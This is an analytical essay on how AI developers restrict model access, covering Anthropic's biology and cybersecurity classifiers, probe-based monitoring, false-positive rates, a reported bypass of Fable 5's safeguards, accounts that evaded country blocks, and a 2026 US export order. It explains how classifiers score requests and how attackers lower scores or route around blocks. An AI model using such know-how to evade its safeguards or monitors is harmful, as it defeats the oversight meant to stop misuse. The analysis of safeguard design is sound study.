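The announcement gave no miss rate, so readers can't weigh the harmless questions that now get through against any harmful ones that also do. "Generally" could mean that the new classifier catches 99% of harmful requests or 90%. Out of 50 harmful requests, it would miss an average of 0.5 at the first rate and five at the second. If misses are as harmful as Anthropic believes, that difference could matter more than the whole 85%.

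Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the number private, since attackers would like to know it too. The number is also hard to measure, because a test set contains only attacks that people have thought of. But without it, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the narrower block is nearly as safe as the broad one. It is also hard to judge how much safety the June block added by refusing everyday questions. It added very little if the narrower classifier, which allows most of those questions, catches almost as much misuse, but if that classifier catches noticeably less, the August change reduced protection.

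### What Fable 5.2 still blocks

After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic kept a safety margin and acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quoted a joke that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reported that users had complained about sessions stopping partway through a task.

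The restriction on research looks odder given Anthropic's own work. *Claude accelerates protein design*, which the company published in August, described its Mythos and Opus models doing tasks from the early stages of drug development. The post acknowledged that Anthropic's most capable model blocked life science research at the time. Scientists outside the company had no general way to use Mythos.

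Fable 5.1 kept the narrower block in September and continued to send life science research and development queries to Opus. Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, does the same. Anthropic says Opus models will still answer many biology queries in its place. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

The fallback has improved since June, because biology questions now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and the questions still go to Opus 5. A researcher who pays for the newest Fable and asks about a virus gets an answer from a model that isn't even the latest Opus.

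The remaining block affects some scientists more than others, as Anthropic's published scores for version 5.2 show. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6%, only slightly below Mythos at 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic gives a score of 85.1% for Mythos and none for Fable. A physicist can treat the two models as equivalent, but a protein designer has to get through the vetting or use something else.

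### Gemini and elections

Companies also block topics for reasons that have little to do with misuse. In March 2024, a year of elections in India, the United States and many other countries, Google began restricting which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Gemini declined the restricted questions and suggested a Google search.

With election questions, the main danger was giving an honest voter a wrong or slanted answer. Better detection of bad intent would not have helped, because the voter had none. Search was also a better substitute for a chatbot than it is in biology, since a search engine can provide poll closing times at least as well as a chatbot can but cannot design a protein.

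Google introduced the restriction during a year of elections, but in early 2025, after that year had ended, Gemini was still declining many questions about elections and political figures. Anthropic had stronger reasons to revisit its block. It was selling Fable partly on the model's ability in science, and every biologist it refused was a customer it might lose, whereas Google probably lost very little when Gemini sent a voter to Google Search.

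## How targeted detection works and where it over-blocks

To block only the harmful requests about a topic, a company needs a classifier that can separate them from legitimate ones. Anthropic's researchers have published their method for building one, along with the classifier's error rates. It rarely blocks most users by mistake, but it makes many more mistakes with specialists, whose ordinary questions are closest to the dangerous ones.

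### From written rules to a threshold

The first step is to write a constitution, which sets out the classifier's rules in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives one for chemical weapons. Its harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and its harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably rare, so the researchers used a language model to write the training examples. They chose one trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and had it write questions covering both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known attacks, so the classifier would learn from many versions of each request. They also added harmless text from contractors.

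Next they trained two classifiers on the labelled examples, one to check the user's question and the other to check the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier scores how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the answer stops there, even if the rest would have been harmless. The classifier scores a long answer about pesticides hundreds of times, and a single mistakenly high score can cut it off.

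The last step is to choose the threshold. Sharma and colleagues started from limits on false positives, rather than deriving the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake, as Elkan's formula does. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. The classifiers could block up to 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and add up to 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer WildChat conversations. A third limit covered harmless prompts that look dangerous.

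A budget like this implies a judgment about how many wrong refusals are as bad as one missed attack, even if nobody writes the number down. Suppose a lower threshold would catch one more attack but also cause 2,000 more wrong refusals. A company that keeps the higher threshold has decided that missing the attack is less bad than 2,000 wrong refusals.

Training on examples from the harmless list also made the classifiers over 40% better at resisting attacks. If a classifier can't recognise that a chemistry lesson is harmless, the researchers have to raise its threshold to stay within the limit on false positives, and more attacks get through. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by finding out which harmless subjects a classifier was blocking, adding them to the list and retraining. Anthropic later narrowed Fable 5's biology block in much the same way.

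### How often the first classifiers blocked real users

The team's prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, so it was hardly targeted. The researchers had prioritized resistance to attack, and no outside tester got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying.

The widely quoted figure of 0.38% comes from the improved version and is an increase in refusals, not a refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations. Claude already refused some requests on its own, and the classifiers added refusals in another 0.38% of conversations, or about 19. According to Anthropic's announcement, the difference was not statistically significant. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited the same figure as a refusal rate.

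The classifiers behind the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A company that protects against more dangers should probably expect more false positives, even if it uses the same technique for each.

Specialists face much higher rates than either average. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26% of the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. A student with routine homework would rarely be blocked, but a research chemist whose questions resembled GPQA's would be blocked about one time in four.

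The gap is smaller in real conversations. Of 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry presumably ask easier questions than those in GPQA.

The people a targeted classifier blocks by mistake are mostly specialists, whereas a topic block also stops school pupils. Part of the reason may be that a small classifier isn't good enough at advanced chemistry to identify a question as harmless. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes that were equally resistant to attack, the larger ones generally blocked fewer of the exam questions by mistake. But larger classifiers need more computation, and the existing pair already added 23.7% to the computation needed for Claude's answers.

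### Checking twice

Constitutional Classifiers++, a January 2026 design by Cunningham and colleagues, addresses both compute use and accuracy. It first replaces the separate question and answer classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An answer that gives a dose per kilogram of body weight could concern a child's painkiller or a poison, and only the question makes clear which. The separate classifiers had missed some attacks in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone.

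The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final design, this check is a *linear probe*, which uses the numbers that Claude computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. Claude already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

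If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the classifier, which takes more compute to run. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and refuses only if the result is too high. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system would therefore have let through more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged.

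If the probe had refused the exchanges it flagged, it would have blocked 110 times as many people. Because it only escalates them to a second check, it can flag anything faintly suspicious. Scientists benefit most from that check, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because they never reach it. Suppose the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage stops 95% of those. The system then stops about 93%, which is lower than either stage's rate. The probe therefore has to flag far more exchanges than it would if it made the final decision.

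Even a topic filter can be a good first stage. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier checks whether a message is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the messages that are. The first check would be a very broad block if it refused requests, but it only selects messages for the second classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The last column shows how many serious attacks testers found. An attack was serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

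| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a headline 40-fold reduction in computing, but this compares the final system with the paper's own exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four systems. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper reports that the final system adds roughly 1% extra computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

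Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but 0.38% is an increase in refusals on one sample of traffic and 0.05% is a refusal rate on another. In the paper's own comparison, the older type of system refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every refused query, so some may have been real misuse.

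The attack figures are based on very few successes. Testers found 13 serious attacks on the oldest system, two on the exchange classifier, five on the third system and one on the last. If the last system were as easy to attack as the third, testers making the same number of attempts would have found one attack or none almost half the time. The results give some reason to think that the newer designs are harder to attack than the oldest one, but little basis for ranking the newer designs.

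### A margin of probably harmless requests

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two-stage design. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a probe that escalates anything related to cybersecurity and a trained classifier that helps decide whether to block it. Its predecessor, Fable 5, drew complaints from security professionals as soon as it launched. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a head of research at IBM, who wrote that it rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

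These are anecdotes from two experts, but Anthropic had warned of such mistakes. A two-stage design can rank requests more accurately, but the company still has to choose what to block and how cautious to be.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the choice for cybersecurity. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and at that time also blocked ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. The safety margin lies beyond these requests, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

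Besides catching harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, a margin limits what an attacker gains from fooling the classifier slightly.

Suppose every request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, and requests above 70 are harmful. An attacker finds a trick that lowers the classifier's score by 20 points. If the company blocks at 70, a request with a true score of 85 now scores 65, and the attacker gets harmful help. If the company blocks at 45, it still blocks that request. The trick then works only on requests with true scores between 45 and 65, none of which are harmful. But the company also refuses every honest user whose request falls between 45 and 70.

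The margin does not protect against a trick that lowers scores by 60 points, because every request would then get through. Anthropic is most concerned about a bypass that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It knew of none for Fable 5 when it published the post, though it thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

A margin also helps the company's case only if others agree on where the harmful region begins. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic said this was routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only out of caution. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. But the US government had issued its export order after learning of the researchers'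 report.

### The cost of one fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier in response, and on 30 June 2026 it reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that the company already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't show how well the classifier would do against unreported techniques. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique prevented very little harm. The fix also interrupted programmers more often. It probably helped get Fable back online for everyone, which may well have been worth the interruptions, but that benefit came more from satisfying the government than from stopping attackers.

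Anthropic reduced the interruptions when it released Fable 5.1 in September. In one passage of the announcement, it said the new safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives. In another, it said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct. The reduction also includes vulnerability searches that Anthropic now permits. It had blocked those on purpose, so they were never false positives under its own narrow definition.

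The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean those from launch or the stricter ones from the end of June. Suppose the launch safeguards intervened 10 times in every 100 sessions and the June classifier raised that to 15. A 60% cut from 15 leaves six, which is only 40% below the launch level. So some of the September improvement may have just reversed the June increase.

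Even so, people who program with Claude all day would easily notice a cut of this size, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to make it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

The safety margin on Fable 5.1 stayed wide because the model is better at cyberattacks than earlier models. According to the system card, its safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5 and block more defensive coding. A user who only wants to patch a known flaw may therefore be blocked less often on Opus 5, the weaker model.

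Anthropic has fairly good but limited evidence that the looser rules are safe. The classifiers caught every example in its collection of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, which is reassuring, but the examples may be too easy to reveal any remaining weakness. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone, though in four sessions they got one with the help of a less capable model.

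### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A classifier can score well in testing because the test is too easy. If the harmful examples are about bombs and the harmless ones are about recipes, a classifier that has only learned to recognise the topic of bombs will get nearly everything right, but it will also block legitimate questions from a bomb-disposal technician.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested for this problem with 450 matched pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in similar form. For example, an attacker might want to adapt a piece of malware, while a security analyst wants to understand it. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

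The study used linear probes on five openly available models. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones, then set its threshold to catch about 95% of a second set of harmful requests. In a broad test, the probes gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. They also blocked at most three of 250 harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous.

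Schwarz then used the same probes and thresholds on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

| Model | Harmful requests caught, out of 70 | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. On Llama, the probe let through one of 70 legitimate requests, so it was hardly better than a topic block. The pattern was similar in the other three sets of pairs, where the probes blocked 47 to 100% of legitimate requests.

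Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner 83 to 93% of the time. But one threshold has to work for every topic. Suppose the attacker asking about malware scores 90 and the analyst scores 80, while a fraudster scores 60 and a fraud investigator scores 50. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold low enough to catch the fraudster also blocks the malware analyst.

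Choosing a new threshold using the matched pairs helped, but the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwarz also trained other kinds of classifier on the original broad examples. These blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs instead, the average error on unseen pairs fell sharply, to between 4 and 11% in the three models tested. These classifiers also did well on two other sets of pairs without further training. The models' internal numbers evidently contained enough information to separate the requests, but the original training examples had not taught the classifiers to use it.

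Real requests may be harder to separate than these. A simple classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases had an average error of about 12% after training on the same matched pairs. This suggests the wording often revealed the answer, perhaps because the language models that wrote the pairs made each person's purpose clear. A real analyst in a hurry may paste in malware and ask what it does, and an attacker can send the same request.

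The study's error rates probably don't apply directly to Anthropic's classifiers. Schwarz used small models and trained each probe on only 200 examples, while Anthropic trains on far more data and includes harmless requests close to the dangerous topic. Anthropic also follows its probe with a second classifier, so a probe that flags nearly every request about malware could still be a good first stage, even though it would be useless for refusing requests on its own.

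The results support building the harmless list from legitimate work on the same topic rather than from everyday chat. They also show that a low block rate on questions that merely sound dangerous is a poor guide to how often a classifier will block professionals. A company could publish excellent results on such a test and still block most of the security analysts who use its model.

### What the text cannot show

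Even perfect training has a limit. Schwarz writes the correct label for a request as

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text, I is the person's intent, and C is the context, including their role, their target and whether they have authorisation. A classifier receives T, and can use I and C only as far as the text reveals them.

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to attack its login server. The tester asks a model for an exploit and says the hospital has given permission. A criminal sends the same message. A classifier that uses only the text must give both requests the same score, whatever its size or training data. Even if 99 of every 100 people who send that message are testers, the company has to block all 100 or none, as with a topic block.

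Adding more matched examples can't solve this, because the same text would appear in training with opposite labels. Sharma and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in early experiments. Some of their computer-generated harmless examples were so similar to the harmful ones that they made the training data noisier, so the researchers left them out.

A claim of permission is some evidence that a request is legitimate, but it becomes weaker evidence as attackers learn to make it. If 90% of testers mention permission and only 10% of attackers do, the claim cuts the odds of harm to a ninth of what they were. Once 90% of attackers mention it too, the claim doesn't change the odds at all. The main model may also judge such claims poorly. In Anthropic's own audit, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more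 readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic's rule about finding vulnerabilities relies on evidence that is harder to fake. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but its safeguards block it from looking for them in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code of the systems they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. Having the source code is therefore a rough sign that a user is authorised, and a classifier can check for it from the text alone.

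Access to source code doesn't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers. An attacker can download the source code of any open-source program and ask Fable to look for flaws in it, but a hospital engineer who wants to check an infusion pump's software may have only the binary, because the manufacturer keeps the source code secret. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to examine binaries, but blocks those requests anyway.

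## Blocking by country and nationality

A classifier can't tell from the text who is typing, so developers also restrict access by where users are and which country they or their employers belong to. These rules are easy to write, but developers can enforce them only by using clues about each user, which often suggest the wrong country. For this reason, the US government's June 2026 order against foreign users of Claude also shut out Americans.

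### What each clue gets wrong

To block by country, a developer has to list the countries it won't serve and work out which users are in them. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, and that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China.

Suppose an Indian nurse works at a hospital in Texas on a temporary visa. Her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, points to Texas. Her bank and employer are American, and her driving licence is from Texas. Her phone number might still be Indian, but plenty of Americans have foreign numbers. Only her passport shows her nationality, so a developer can find out where she is without it but would need it to find out whether she is a foreigner.

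Blocking by IP address can wrongly exclude people who travel. An engineer from Munich who flies to Shanghai can lose access for the week he is there, although his job and his questions haven't changed. People can also disguise their location, and strangers sometimes share an IP address. Bank cards and phone numbers change less often, so they may reflect where someone used to live. A Russian who moved to Warsaw last month may have a Polish IP address and a Russian card, and a developer that relies on the card will turn her away.

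Chinese companies could get around Anthropic's country list by using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The rule therefore applies even if nobody at the company means harm, so a designer in Berlin can lose access to Claude at work because a Chinese company owns the studio.

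Indirect ownership is also hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Berlin studio. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which is under the limit. But the Chinese company has a majority at each step and can probably decide what the studio does. The announcement gives no formula for such cases.

Identity documents are better evidence, but many don't show nationality. Anthropic has begun asking some users for a government ID and a selfie, which Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds. An early version of Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists driving licences among the accepted documents, so the nurse could pass the check without revealing that she is Indian. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which are probably more common among people who have just moved to a country. According to ID Tech's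 *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users will face the check.

The number of people these rules lock out by mistake is hard to estimate. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but its grounds for a ban include breaches of its usage policy and terms of service as well as its region policy. The total also leaves out everyone who saw that Claude wasn't available in their country and never opened an account.

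### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

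Lutnick used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules don't treat everyone born abroad as foreign. An Indian engineer with permanent residence in the US is exempt, but a nurse on a temporary visa is not. To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have had to know each user's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

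Anthropic would also have had to find out quickly, because it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 on for everyone who appeared to be in the United States, and 2% of them had been foreign nationals without permanent residence, every million users would have included 20,000 people the order forbade it to serve. An ordinary safeguard can be worth having even if it lets a few harmful requests through, but the order allowed no errors. Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick, but it would have excluded only foreigners who answered honestly, because a spy would have claimed to be a US citizen.

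Checking passports wouldn't have solved the problem for business customers either. Many companies build Claude into their own software, so requests reach Anthropic from a company's system rather than from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned these customers that foreign employees and contractors might be using the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic might know that a request came from a bank without knowing which of the bank's 10,000 employees had caused it.

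A developer can limit a block to one group only if it can check who belongs to that group. Anthropic could not check that evening which of its customers were foreigners, so it turned both models off for all of them.

Users lost less in the shutdown than they might have, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Most went back to Opus 4.8, which had been the best public Claude model earlier that week. Security teams that needed the stronger model lost more.

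### What the government feared

The government feared that a hostile state would get hold of an unusually good hacking tool. Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate trigger was the report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

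An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks. If that was the plan, the government, like Anthropic with its block on biology questions, accepted many false positives for a while to reduce a danger quickly.

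The two sides disagree about the phone calls that day. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company hadn't taken the concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving any details, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

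Some of the best evidence for the government's fear comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes a group that used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments, with methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It also attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. With one exception, the misuse in the report involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos, but groups that put this much effort into weaker models would presumably want the stronger ones too.

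The report also helps explain why the government might refuse to exempt allies. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a ban on users in China and Russia would not have caught them. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for UK nationals and companies. A US official called the idea of exempting any country "completely illogical", according to a New York Post article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

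A ban on all foreigners might not have stopped the next group either, because other operators in Anthropic's report appeared to be in the United States. Blocking by apparent location would have shut out a hospital in Manchester and let those operators through. Turning the models off stopped them, but also cut off American users.

### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the flaws found through the bypass were minor and already known, and that weaker models could find them too. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

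This objection is strong if the bypass could only find such flaws, because cutting off a spy's access to Fable 5 would then have achieved very little. But officials may have been more concerned about what else the bypass could unlock. Sources told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow.

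The disagreement is partly about how much one narrow bypass reveals about the chance of a wide one. Nobody had found a wide bypass in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government, but Anthropic admitted that someone probably would eventually. Two officials could look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions if one thought a wide bypass was a month away and the other thought it was two years away.

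The published evidence favors Anthropic in this argument. It later named the models that could match Fable 5's results, and people outside the company could test them. The government has given much less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said it didn't need their review. Secrecy may be reasonable when the subject is hacking tools, but it means outsiders can examine only one side's tests.

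Anthropic also objected to the process. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law with clear and transparent procedures. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised a similar concern in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked the department what evidence it had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether it had tested all the models against the same standard.

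The order's breadth is hardest to defend on the order's own legal terms. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but calls a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. The firm also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the department had long treated remote access to software as outside its rules.

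### From nationality to employer

On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the sentence exempting the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", along with Anthropic's own foreign staff.

A Canadian engineer could now use the model if she worked at an approved power company, but not if she worked at an unlisted one. Access depended on her employer rather than her nationality. Anthropic can check this because it knows which organisations it has contracts with, and they know who works for them. Switching to a trait that Anthropic could verify let the government approve some foreigners without approving them all.

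The same approach would have been much harder for Fable 5, because members of the public have no employer to vouch for them. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, so access to that model also began with named organisations rather than a nationality test.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a replacement classifier against the reported bypass, though neither model had become better at identifying foreign users. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls. In effect, it traded a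 nationality-based block for better detection of misuse and more information about it.

### Who loses access without meaning harm

Even a developer with perfect information would wrongly block some people under these rules. The table shows how Anthropic's country list, its ownership rule and the June order would apply to five people if the company could check everything about them.

| User | Country list | Ownership rule | June order |
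|---|---|---|---|
| Indian nurse in Texas on a temporary visa | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Indian engineer in Texas with permanent residence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| German designer in Berlin whose studio has a Chinese majority owner | Allowed | Blocked at work | Blocked |
| Canadian developer in Toronto who works for a US company | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| American on a business trip to Shanghai for a US company | Blocked | Allowed | Probably blocked |

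It is unclear whether the restrictions covered Americans travelling abroad. Lutnick's letter restricted sending the models out of the country as well as giving them to foreigners, but Anthropic's public statement mentioned only foreign nationals.

The example of the Canadian developer resembles a real case. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. The Next Web (2026) reported that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government in June and dropped the lawsuit after access was restored, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

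Residents of allied countries were the largest group that the government had no particular reason to suspect. Anthropic had given about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered international partners' cyber defenders as well as foreign employees of US companies. Wrongly blocking these defenders could also increase the harm from attackers who aren't blocked. If a hospital's security team can't use the model to find a flaw, an attacker with another tool may find it first.

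Cutting off allies can also lead them to seek other suppliers. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be making a mistake if they accepted the situation and didn't diversify. A government that follows this advice may move its hospitals and banks to models that American officials can't influence and American safeguards don't cover.

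### Researchers who hid their location

Anthropic's September report also describes scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve who got past its country block through a platform that concealed where they worked. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions.

Anthropic found out in May 2026 from the content of a request rather than the user's location. Its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to change how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The combination worried Anthropic, which investigated and found the platform and the countries behind it.

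Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that other companies' more permissive models received the biology questions Claude would refuse. The classifier had stopped the original request, but the country block had not stopped the researchers and had kept the operator out for a few days at most.

A second researcher hid their location and spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The country block failed here too, but the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on its stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weakest models gave mostly clerical help. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate fits what it knows about those older models' limited ability in biology.

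The country rule was more useful in two cases involving toxins. Anthropic had built its classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons, so the classifier let most of their work through. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic couldn't prove what either researcher intended, but it could show that both had broken the rule on supported regions, and it banned them for that.

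A country rule can give a developer grounds to act even if it fails to keep people out. An investigator who has found a suspicious account only has to show that it breaks the rule, not that its owner is planning a weapon. The rule helps much less in finding the account, because someone who hides their location well looks like any other user.

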